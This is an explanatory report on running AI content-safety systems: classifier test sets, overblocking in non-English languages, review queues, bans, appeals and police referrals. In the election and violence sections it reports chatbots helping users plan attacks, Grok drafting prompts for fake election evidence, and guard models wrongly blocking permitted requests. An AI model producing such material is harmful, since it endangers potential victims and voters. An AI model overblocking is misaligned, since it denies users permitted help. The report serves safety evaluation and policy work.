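A company can avoid many of these problems by building its own test, starting with several sets of examples that it scores separately.

| Test set | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Random sample of recent use, labelled by staff | False positive rate |
| Known violations | Confirmed cases and examples written by experts | Recall |
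| Adversarial requests | Testers who try to obtain forbidden content | Recall against determined users |
| Harmless look-alikes | Permitted requests on the same subjects | Overblocking, meaning wrongful blocks of permitted content |

A random sample of traffic cannot measure recall when violations are very rare. In the worked example, staff would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find one dangerous one. The company therefore needs to collect violations separately. It should not combine the results into one score, because that score would depend on how many examples of each kind the company happened to include.

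Look-alikes are most useful when paired with the harmful requests they resemble. If the test includes a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog, it should also include a question from an owner whose dog has eaten something poisonous. Where they could, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers paired harmful training examples with harmless ones from the same subject area. They also added disguised spelling to both kinds so the model could not simply treat odd spelling as a sign of harm, and test writers can do the same.

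The sets also have to be large enough. If a filter flags none of n harmless examples, there is 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about:

3 ÷ n

A filter that wrongly flags none of 3,000 harmless conversations could therefore still have a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce 10,000 wrong flags a day in the worked example. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, the company would need about 300,000 harmless conversations without a wrong flag. Small samples of violations also give uncertain estimates. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts, or 84%, but calculated that the true rate could be as low as 71%.

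Staff should hold back one set of examples until they have finished adjusting the filter, because each time they change a threshold to improve a test result, they fit the filter more closely to that test. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers reserved a set before they began work and used it only once, after they had stopped changing the model.

Testers should send these examples through the complete product, with the same time limits, modes and tools that users have. In Leong's study, when OpenAI's o3 model served as the filter, its output sometimes hit a length limit before it had given a usable score. A limit of 46 tokens was enough to score half of the harmless prompts, but scoring half of the adversarial prompts took 117. At a limit between those figures, the filter would score most harmless prompts but fail to score most adversarial ones. Leong could not separate the effect of the attacks'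 harmfulness from that of their length and wording, but in either case a test with a generous limit would not reveal the problem.

### Overblocking and weak languages

An average can hide poor results for a small group of users. Suppose 95% of a service's traffic is in English, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 5% is in another language, with a rate of 2%. The overall rate is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

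That looks low, yet slightly more than half of all wrong flags fall on the 5% of traffic in the other language.

*Exstill* (2026) compared six guard models on 72,229 examples in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. On prompts in the five languages other than English, the models' scores ranged from 56.3 to 88.3. The models differed even more in how often they flagged harmless content. These five languages are widely used and have plenty of training data, so the results are unlikely to show the worst case.

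Whether a filter blocks too much or too little can also depend on the language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guard models that check what AI agents do. In languages other than English, open models with 17 billion to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, while the models that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Neither problem appeared in the English tests. Guard models built for agents were the most sensitive to language.

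Even before translation, the open models wrongly flagged 26% to 37% of harmless cases with one set of instructions. Translation mostly affected long instructions that listed several tasks, and its effect was largest in languages with little training data. A company with a small testing budget could therefore start with translated examples of that type.

These results are somewhat uncertain because nobody on the research team could read Swahili or Amharic. The team relied on two judges and on translating the texts back, so some of the guard models' apparent mistakes could come from poor translations. A company that serves speakers of these languages should pay some of them to write and label test examples, which would also cover slang and local insults that translated tests leave out.

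A classifier may overblock text because of the script it is written in. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a way to build training data so that non-Latin script does not raise the unsafe score. Staff can check for this problem by translating plainly harmless messages, such as recipes and train times, into languages that use non-Latin scripts and comparing the scores.

Testers can use a similar method to compare groups of people. OpenAI used sentence templates to train its moderation model, and testers can use them too. They take a harmless sentence, change only the ethnic group or religion it mentions, and see whether the score changes. Such tests do not show whether the filter misses more violations involving one group than another, as OpenAI's CSAM classifier did. To measure that, the company needs labelled violations for each group.

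If the results differ, the company can set a separate threshold for each language or translate messages into English before filtering them. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* describes both as untested remedies for overblocking. A separate threshold also cannot fix a classifier that barely works in a language, because harmful and harmless messages will get similar scores and no threshold will separate them well.

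Published results often make these comparisons difficult. OpenAI says its latest moderation model improved accuracy across forty languages, but its document for developers gives scores only by category. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test that compares 11 guard models with a new one, reports recall and false positive rates together. It highlights low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the violations, which is sensible because a filter that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

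### The Brennan Center's election tests

Companies also benefit from outside testers, who may look for problems their own staff have not considered. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested AI tools on election disinformation between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the method in Hendrix's interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). The researchers began with false claims that recur in US elections, such as rigged voting machines and stuffed ballot boxes. They asked chatbots to draft 100 prompts for generating fake evidence of these claims. Most of the chatbots declined, but xAI's Grok wrote the prompts, which the researchers then tried on several tools.

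Every tool produced some deceptive material. The results included images of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and of a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. In a separate part of the study, all six chatbots tested consistently disputed false election claims in text. A company that tested only its chatbot's written answers would have missed the problem with images.

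The researchers reran their image prompts in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026) that only one of the six companies had made real safety improvements. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others had changed little. The table combines that account with Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

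| Tool | First round | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally produced realistic fakes | Consistently produced cartoons for election fraud prompts |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Produced more realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

ChatGPT's two modes had also behaved differently in the first round. The slower mode would create a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, but the fast mode removed the label on request. In October, the fast mode drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower mode refused. Testing every mode is an easy way for a company to find such gaps before outsiders do.

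Some tools changed one detail of a forbidden scene instead of refusing to generate it. Runway, for example, replaced ballots with ordinary mail, but another company's tool reversed the change. Ahmed concludes that refusing may sometimes be better. A company that uses safe substitutes should at least test how easily someone could reverse them.

An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) gives a better indication of how often each tool failed, which the number of companies that improved does not show. The Center ran 40 prompts on each of four image generators and obtained election disinformation in 41% of cases overall and 65% for Midjourney. Midjourney's rate represents only 26 of 40 pictures, so the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. If a later test of the same size found 55%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

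Image generators also produce different results each time from the same prompt. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, which tested prompts about candidates in the 2024 European elections, found the outputs so random that audits need very large samples. Meta AI's refusal in April and compliance in October could therefore reflect a change in its safeguards or random variation under the same safeguards. Repeating each prompt many times in both rounds would help show which.

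A fake picture does not always mean that a filter malfunctioned. When the researchers tested Grok, its list of forbidden activities did not include election disinformation, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. According to EconoTimes, the tests measured how the tools responded to prompts, not how many voters saw such pictures or whether anyone changed their vote.

A generator could do well on tests of this kind by refusing every request about elections, including one for a poster telling people where to vote. A company that repeats the Brennan Center's test should therefore add permitted election requests. AlgorithmWatch found, for example, that Midjourney refused every prompt containing the name "Trump", even though many other people have that name. The tools it tested failed to produce 40 of the requested images, almost all for prompts in German.

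### Repeating the tests after launch

A good test result can become outdated within weeks because companies often change their models, policies and filters. After each change, staff should run the old and new versions on the same examples. They can also run a new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its cascade, and review a sample of cases where the two versions disagree.

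Regular tests can also detect unannounced changes. Greene et al. (2025) audited image generators every week around the 2024 US election. They note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main parties' candidates in the month before the vote. This figure shows that the safeguards were in use, but not how many forbidden pictures got through or how many requests were blocked by mistake.

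Between tests, software can compare the filter's recent scores with those from an earlier period and alert staff if the pattern changes. A rise in scores could mean that more people are misusing the service, or that a news event has led harmless users to discuss violence. Someone has to read a sample to find out which. The alarm also has to be calibrated to the service's own traffic. Leong found that one common method raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic, like that of a real service, unless it was recalibrated. With that many false alarms, staff may start to ignore them.

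## Reviewing flags and acting on accounts

Reviewers can receive hundreds of flags at once, so a company needs a procedure for deciding which to read first, what counts as a violation and what to do about the accounts involved. The first step is triage, or sorting flags by urgency and severity.

### From flag to verdict

Reviewers at OpenAI read a flagged message in context, and the context often determines their verdict. "I'll finish him tonight" is alarming on its own but harmless in a conversation about a chess tournament. The table shows the possible verdicts, with invented examples.

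| Verdict | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No violation, or low risk | The chess player's message | The reviewer dismisses the flag or lowers its priority |
| Violation | A request for a threatening letter to a neighbour | The company acts on the account |
| Unclear | Angry messages about a named colleague | Someone reviews the case in more detail |
| Signs of serious real-world harm | The same messages, then questions about when the colleague leaves work | Investigators assess the risk using structured criteria |

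OpenAI reserves the last step, which may lead to a police referral, for a small share of cases.

Reviewers have to decide separately whether the user broke a rule and whether anyone is in danger. If the review form allows only one answer, a reviewer might ban a user who is planning an attack and close the case, even though the ban does not protect the target.

Reviewers should also consider whether the account's owner wrote the messages. OpenAI treats a restriction for suspected unauthorised access differently from a safety suspension. Users who appeal a warning or closure can give the dates when they think someone else was using their account.

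Anthropic also begins with automated detection, but its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a second source of flags for the services the EU law covers. A user report can reveal harm that the filters missed, such as a fake picture circulating at a school. It can also be malicious, so it needs the same review as any other flag.

### Which flag to read first

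Severity is how bad the harm would be, and urgency is how soon it could happen. A queue needs both, as these invented cases and target times show.

| Flag | Severity | Urgency | Start review within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to attack a workplace tomorrow | High | High | 15 minutes |
| Old abuse image in an upload, account already suspended | High | Lower | 4 hours |
| Insults aimed at a classmate, still continuing | Medium | Medium | 8 hours |
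| One gory picture that the filter blocked | Low | Low | 3 days, or a sample only |

Software can put flags in an initial order for review, but a high score may not measure urgency. For example, Google's tool for CSAM assigns each file a review priority, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers explains that a higher priority means the file is more likely to contain CSAM. It does not mean that a child is in immediate danger. A company that sorts its queue only by such scores could leave an uncertain but urgent threat waiting behind hundreds of near-certain matches.

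### How many reviewers a service needs

Suppose a service receives 600 flags a day, each review takes 10 minutes, and a reviewer can read for six hours per shift. The number of reviewers it needs on duty each day is:

600 × 10 ÷ (6 × 60) ≈ 16.7

The service therefore needs 17 reviewers on duty each day. If each reviewer works five days a week, it has to employ at least 24 to cover all seven days, before allowing for holidays and illness.

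The table compares how 17 and 20 reviewers on duty would handle a news event that doubles the flags to 1,200 a day for three days. It assumes that they start with no backlog and read flags in order of arrival.

| | 17 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags they can review per day | 612 | 720 |
| Backlog after three days | 1,764 | 1,440 |
| Wait for a new flag | 2.9 days | 2 days |
| Time to clear the backlog once flags return to 600 a day | 147 days | 12 days |

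The three extra reviewers shorten the wait by less than a day but cut recovery time from almost five months to under two weeks. A team just large enough for an average day has almost no spare time to catch up.

Triage lets reviewers read the most urgent flags first during the surge. If 5% of flags are urgent, 60 urgent flags arrive each day, and two reviewers can read them all. But if the first sort wrongly marks one in ten of these as routine, six urgent flags a day go into the slow queue. Staff should therefore check a random sample of the flags marked routine every day.

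During a surge in flags, reviewers could keep up by spending five minutes on each one instead of ten, but they would have less time to read the context, and reading context is the main reason to use human reviewers. Raising the threshold for flagging mild categories until the surge ends would usually do less harm.

Urgent flags also arrive at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, which requires at least five employees. A small company may have to settle for an on-call rota and an alarm for the most serious flags.

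### Choosing an action

The more severe the action a company takes on an account, the more harm a mistake generally does. Some of that harm remains even after the company corrects the mistake, and this lasting harm should determine whether software may act alone.

| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Block one output | The user has to change the request | Software |
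| Warn the user | Worry, or avoiding a permitted subject | Software |
| Limit a feature | Part of the service is unavailable | Software, with review on request |
| Suspend for a fixed time | Missed work for hours or days | Software for short suspensions, a person for long ones |
| Ban the account | Loss of the service and perhaps of saved work | A person, except in clear cases such as bulk fake accounts |
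| Ban linked accounts | Other people may lose their accounts too | A person |

Limiting a feature can protect others while leaving the user with most of the service. In a report covering 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI lists several such limits, including stopping a user from sharing conversations by link and restricting a custom version of ChatGPT to its creator.

Waiting for a human reviewer can also cause harm. If an account is producing fake nude pictures of classmates every minute, software should suspend it immediately, and a reviewer should confirm or lift the suspension soon afterwards. That works only if reviewers take these cases first. With a three-day backlog, a 24-hour suspension would otherwise end before anyone had read the flag.

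Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager for breaking its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). The company can restore a wrongly banned account within minutes, but the family's trust may take longer to repair. A person should therefore check these bans before the company notifies parents.

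### ChatGPT's response to searches for abuse material

OpenAI announced a graded response to attempts to find CSAM on November 16, 2026. As Newsroom America describes it, the scheme has these steps:

1. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user toward help.
2. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation.
3. It pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours but keeps specialist support available.
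4. If the user repeats the violation, OpenAI may impose longer restrictions and ultimately close the account or report the user to the authorities.

There is some evidence that warnings work. Over about two years, Pornhub's UK site showed a warning 4.4 million times when people searched for terms linked to child abuse, and in half the cases a chatbot also told them where to get help. WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* (2024) reported that the warnings reduced such searches and that scores of people sought support. Those people were few compared with the number of warnings, so the drop in searches is the stronger reason to copy the idea. However, some people may have searched elsewhere, and the trial tested only messages, not suspending access for a day.

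A graded response also limits the damage from mistakes. A social worker whose question triggers the filter loses access for a day instead of losing the account, although the removed conversation may have contained useful work. But repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than they seem. If the social worker asks 100 legitimate questions and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least three wrong flags is about 32%. A reviewer should therefore read the earlier flags before imposing a harsher penalty, and old flags should eventually stop counting.

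Immediate bans are still appropriate in some cases, and OpenAI has used them for CSAM uploads and requests. A company that uses both pauses and immediate bans has to define the difference between searching for material and requesting it, because the same sentence could otherwise lead to a one-day pause or a permanent ban.

### Appeals

Users can appeal OpenAI's warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, usually through a link in the email announcing the decision. Users banned by Anthropic log in to reach an appeal form. They can also delete their account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Exports make a mistaken ban less harmful because users can keep working with their saved material while waiting for a decision on their appeal.

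Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals. The table combines those in Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% |

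The last row is not the share of bans that were wrong. Both spammers with disposable accounts and wrongly banned people who expect to lose have little reason to appeal. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. To estimate its error rate, a company should have people review a random sample of all bans. If a sample showed that 2% of Anthropic's bans were mistaken, that would mean 29,000 wrong bans in the second half of 2025, 17 times the number it overturned.

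Companies rely on appeals because reviewing every ban would take far more staff. Anthropic banned about 7,900 accounts a day in that half-year. If each review took ten minutes and reviewers read for six hours a day, it would need about 220 people to review every ban but only eight to review the appeals. Anthropic does not say how many bans a person reviewed in advance, and some grounds for a ban, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, need little judgement.

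An appeal checks the first decision better if a different person reviews it and can see both the original evidence and the user's explanation. The notice sent to the user should identify the rule and roughly when the alleged violation happened, because otherwise an innocent user can only guess what to explain.

Appeals are a slow remedy for software errors that affect many people at once. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some users and restored their access in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). But in *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella wrote that appeals were being denied without explanation after a bug deactivated accounts. Someone replied, confirming a known error and telling anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. After such an error, staff should search for every affected account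 and restore them together, without waiting for users to complain.

Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's October announcement gave no figures for chats ended or accounts paused or banned. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The report would be much more useful if it included the number of appeals and their results.

### Users who come back

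A banned user can often open another account within minutes. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. It suggests that developers compare identifiers such as usernames, email addresses and device IDs.

These signals vary in strength. Siblings may share a tablet, and hundreds of people may use the same library computer, so a matching device should lead to a review rather than directly to a ban. Two or three independent matches, along with the same kind of violation, are much stronger evidence. A graded scheme is easy to defeat without some way to connect accounts, because each new account starts at the first warning.

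Companies can also warn one another. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. A mistake by one company could affect a person's accounts at several others, so each should investigate a shared signal before acting on it.

### Limiting action to one user of an app

When an app sends all its users' requests through one developer account, the company that runs the model may not be able to tell those users apart. Anthropic bases its warnings to such developers on violations across their entire account. One user of a homework app who repeatedly breaks the rules could therefore cause a warning about the whole app.

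Builders can send OpenAI a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one user instead of a whole app. Suppose a homework app has 20,000 pupils and one of them repeatedly asks for violent threats. If the requests carry codes, OpenAI can block that pupil while the others keep working, and tell the builder which code was involved. The builder then looks up the code, reviews the pupil's account and decides what else to do.

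The code has to stay the same for one person and differ between people. A code made from an email address changes when the user changes the address, so an internal account number, scrambled before it leaves the app, is usually better. Builders also need to check that every route to the model includes the code. Requests sent directly to OpenAI's image service carry it in a field called "user", and without it those requests cannot be traced to a person. The code also cannot identify someone who registers with the app again, so detecting returning users remains partly the builder's job.

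### Protecting users and reviewers

Reviewers may read conversations about illness, sex or family quarrels that turn out to break no rule. OpenAI says it limits their access, keeps their work inside secure systems and holds them to confidentiality requirements. A company can go further by showing only the flagged passage and its context at first, and asking for a written reason before a reviewer opens other conversations. It can also hide names and email addresses until a decision requires them. Someone outside the review team should check the access records, because a reviewer might otherwise look up a former partner without anyone noticing.

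Reviewing flagged content can also harm the reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said viewing disturbing content had damaged their mental health. OpenAI advises developers to provide training, support and a well-being programme, and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure. For text, a tool can show a summary first, so the reviewer opens the full conversation only when the summary is not enough to decide. But summaries can leave out the decisive sentence, so they are safer for dismissing mild flags than for judging threats.

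Shorter periods of exposure require more staff. If the service with 600 flags a day limited each reviewer to four hours of reading instead of six, it would need 25 reviewers on duty instead of 17. A company that sets such a limit without hiring will either build up a backlog or push its reviewers to decide faster.

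## When a user may harm themselves or others

Banning an account does not help a user who is thinking of suicide, and it may not protect a person whom the user has threatened. In such cases a company has to decide whether to offer help, tell someone close to the user, or call the police. It often has little evidence beyond what the user typed.

### Responding to signs of suicide or self-harm

OpenAI can refer cases of danger to others to the police, but it handles danger to the user differently. According to a Gizmodo report on an earlier description of the company's practice, ChatGPT acknowledges the feelings of a user who writes about self-harm and steers them towards help. The difference is reasonable because a person who confides suicidal thoughts has usually broken no rule, and an unexpected visit from armed officers could make the situation worse.

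The response should depend on how close the person seems to acting, as in these invented cases.

| What the user writes | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Asks for help with an essay on suicide prevention | Answer normally |
| Says that life has felt pointless lately | Acknowledge this, ask about it and mention where to find support |
| Says that they have been thinking about suicide | Ask whether they are in immediate danger, give a local crisis line and encourage them to contact someone they trust |
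| Says that they intend to act tonight | Urge them to call the emergency services, keep the conversation open and alert a human reviewer |

The model should withhold information about methods in all four conversations, but it should do more than refuse. Someone who gets only a refusal and a phone number may close the app.

Crisis lines differ by country, so a service needs an up-to-date list and the user's approximate location. If the location is unknown, the chatbot can ask for it.

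A model's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a builder should run a separate classifier throughout and have the app itself display crisis information. The user will then see a crisis line even if the model doesn't mention one.

### Telling parents or a trusted contact

OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025. Parents with linked accounts cannot read their teenager's conversations. OpenAI's alerts about possible acute distress arrive by email, text message or push notification and include only what parents need to support the teenager's safety. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to add alerts about eating disorders within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

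Alerts to parents reach only families who have linked their accounts, and a teenager who fears them can use another chatbot. A parent may also be the cause of the distress. If a teenager describes being beaten at home, alerting the parent who did it could put the teenager in more danger. The reviewer should check for signs of abuse before sending an alert and, if there are any, consider contacting a child protection service instead.

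OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify when the user may need support. This avoids much of the privacy problem because the user chooses the person and agrees in advance. But it helps only people who set it up before a crisis, and a contact chosen two years ago might now be a former partner. A service that offers the feature should regularly ask users to confirm their choice and tell contacts what to do if they receive an alert.

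### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. In its analysis of the bill, the state legislature gave Replika and Character.ai as examples and contrasted them with general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A company whose general assistant also acts as a friend or partner should get legal advice before assuming the law does not cover it.

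An operator must keep a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on its website. Without such a protocol, the chatbot may not talk to users at all, according to the digest of the law by the California State Legislature (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists further duties:

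- Direct users to crisis helplines.
- Give a clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- Warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must describe their protocols and give the number of times they directed users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must not include personal information. The office will publish data from these reports. Anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator.

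The yearly count of helpline notices will be a poor measure of how well a chatbot protects people. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users in crisis and show a helpline to 900 of them. If the second also shows it to 50,000 users who were sad about a football result but not in crisis, it will report 50,900 notices and the first will report 900, even though both reached the same number of people in crisis.

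The right to sue could encourage operators to behave like the second service. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that companies afraid of liability will recommend 988, the US crisis line, even when no one has mentioned suicide, or will cut conversations off. But without any liability, a company might neglect its protocol. A law could reduce both problems by protecting operators that follow a sound protocol, even when that protocol fails to prevent a death.

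Nearly a dozen states now have similar laws, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* notes that none of them sets a threshold for ending a conversation. A California bill described by the California State Assembly would set a threshold for pausing one. After a user's first statement suggesting an intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would display a warning and the 988 number. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the statement.

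Pausing the conversation until a moderator reviews it makes more sense for a user planning to hurt someone else than for one who is suicidal. If the moderator takes three hours to reach the case, a suicidal person spends those hours without even the chatbot to talk to. Users would also soon learn that telling the truth about their intentions a second time ends the conversation.

### How well chatbots respond

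In a *JAMA Network Open* study reported by HealthDay, Ryan Brewster and colleagues examined 75 conversations with 25 chatbots about adolescent health crises. They rated 62.7% of the responses as empathetic but only 46.7% as appropriate. At least 12 of the 75 responses were therefore empathetic but not appropriate, so a warm tone is not good evidence that a chatbot is safe.

All the general assistants in the study had a content policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companion platforms. Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any procedure for verifying age. Because the study included only about three conversations per chatbot, its results are better evidence about chatbots in general than about any one product.

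The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested how chatbots respond to users who seem to be planning violence. Between November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations (Engadget, *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). The prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks.

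Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Perplexity did so in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Claude was the only one that consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of responses. The companies have since replaced many of these models, so the ranking may be out of date. The test covered only what the chatbots wrote. A chatbot could have given a bad answer while the company's filters flagged the account for review, or refused without anyone at the company noticing the threat.

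Newer products have also done badly in outside tests. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a US child safety group, found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia, Canada, killed eight people and injured at least 25. The suspect, an 18-year-old, was dead at the scene from an apparently self-inflicted injury. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

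Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated the case. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

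OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the shooting. When the suspect's name became public, the company found that the suspect had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. It then gave the police that account too.

OpenAI explained its decision in a February 26, 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, two days after meeting with several ministers. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, regular checks of the thresholds for flagging violence, and referrals of distressed users to local help.

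The filter therefore worked, at least for the first account. The failures came later, when the company decided not to call the police and when the banned user was able to keep using ChatGPT. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the company's decision.

It is much less clear whether a call would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the suspect, having visited the home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI had the violent conversations, and published accounts do not indicate that the police knew about them. The conversations and the police history would have been more alarming together than separately, but the police might still have lacked grounds to act over the next eight months.

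Families of victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries.

### The old test and the new one

Under its old test, OpenAI called the police only if it found a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025, its staff looked for planning as evidence of that risk. The company still requires a credible and imminent risk, but it has since made its criteria more flexible, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. The table applies a plausible reading of both tests to invented conversations.

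| Conversation | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A user names a colleague, mentions owning a gun and chooses a day | Refer | Refer |
| A user spends several days describing a school shooting and praising past attackers, but names no school or date | Probably no referral | Possible referral |
| A user writes similar scenes for a novel, with notes on plot and characters | No referral | No referral without other signs of danger |

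When a user has not stated a plan, reviewers need to look for other signs of danger. Behavioral Health Link's *Developing Crisis Service Tools For Preventing Harm to Others* describes how crisis lines assess callers. Staff consider the caller's intent, including any preparations, what might hold them back, and their capability, such as whether they have a gun or can easily reach the intended victim. A user who wants to hurt a brother on another continent is less of an immediate danger than one who works beside the person they are threatening.

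Unlike a crisis line worker, a reviewer who reads a conversation afterwards usually can't ask the person about these things, so some answers will be missing. The police may be able to find them, for example by checking gun records. This is a reason to refer some cases in which the conversation alone is inconclusive.

The word "imminent" remains a problem. The attack in Tumbler Ridge came about eight months after the flagged conversations, so even a reviewer who had correctly predicted it might have concluded that it was not imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered the same conversations today. The company must therefore interpret "imminent" fairly broadly, or refer accounts that show signs of a possible attack when it cannot tell how soon one might happen. It should write down which rule it uses, because two reviewers could otherwise reach opposite decisions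 on the same case.

O'Leary's statement is also weak evidence that the new test works, because OpenAI made the statement after the attack, when it knew the right answer. A better check would give experts old cases, including harmless ones, without telling them the outcomes.

OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter, possibly before the attack. The letter mentions no effort to apply the new criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Any company that loosens its criteria should review recent cases that narrowly failed to meet the old ones, because some of those users may still be dangerous.

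### Over 200 referrals

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to the authorities more than 200 times, or more than twice a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not break the number down by country, type of threat or result, and gave no figure for an earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the looser test increased referrals, or how many referrals concerned people who were never dangerous.

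These referrals are separate from police requests for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. OpenAI seems to contact the police about urgent dangers much more often than the police contact OpenAI, though the figures for referrals and requests cover different periods.

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

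The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) attributes the release to delays in the investigation, so the release is not evidence that the accusation was false. The arrest also does not show that OpenAI prevented a murder.

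The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed that whole conversations need to be examined. The replies can change the meaning of a user's message. "Yes, do it on Friday" could answer a question about a murder or about a chapter in which a character commits one. A company that makes a referral should preserve both sides of the conversation and include enough of the replies for the police to understand the user's messages.

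### Anthropic's two reports to the police

Anthropic has also contacted the police about users, as *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man later said he had been joking, and by September 4 police had not arrested him.

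About six weeks later, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested the woman, who now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

Both messages named a target and a weapon, so these cases were easier to judge than the one in June 2025. The first arrived on a Friday but did not reach the police until Tuesday, more than three and a half days later. Brinsa's account does not explain the delay, but a company that receives such threats needs someone who can act on them sooner.

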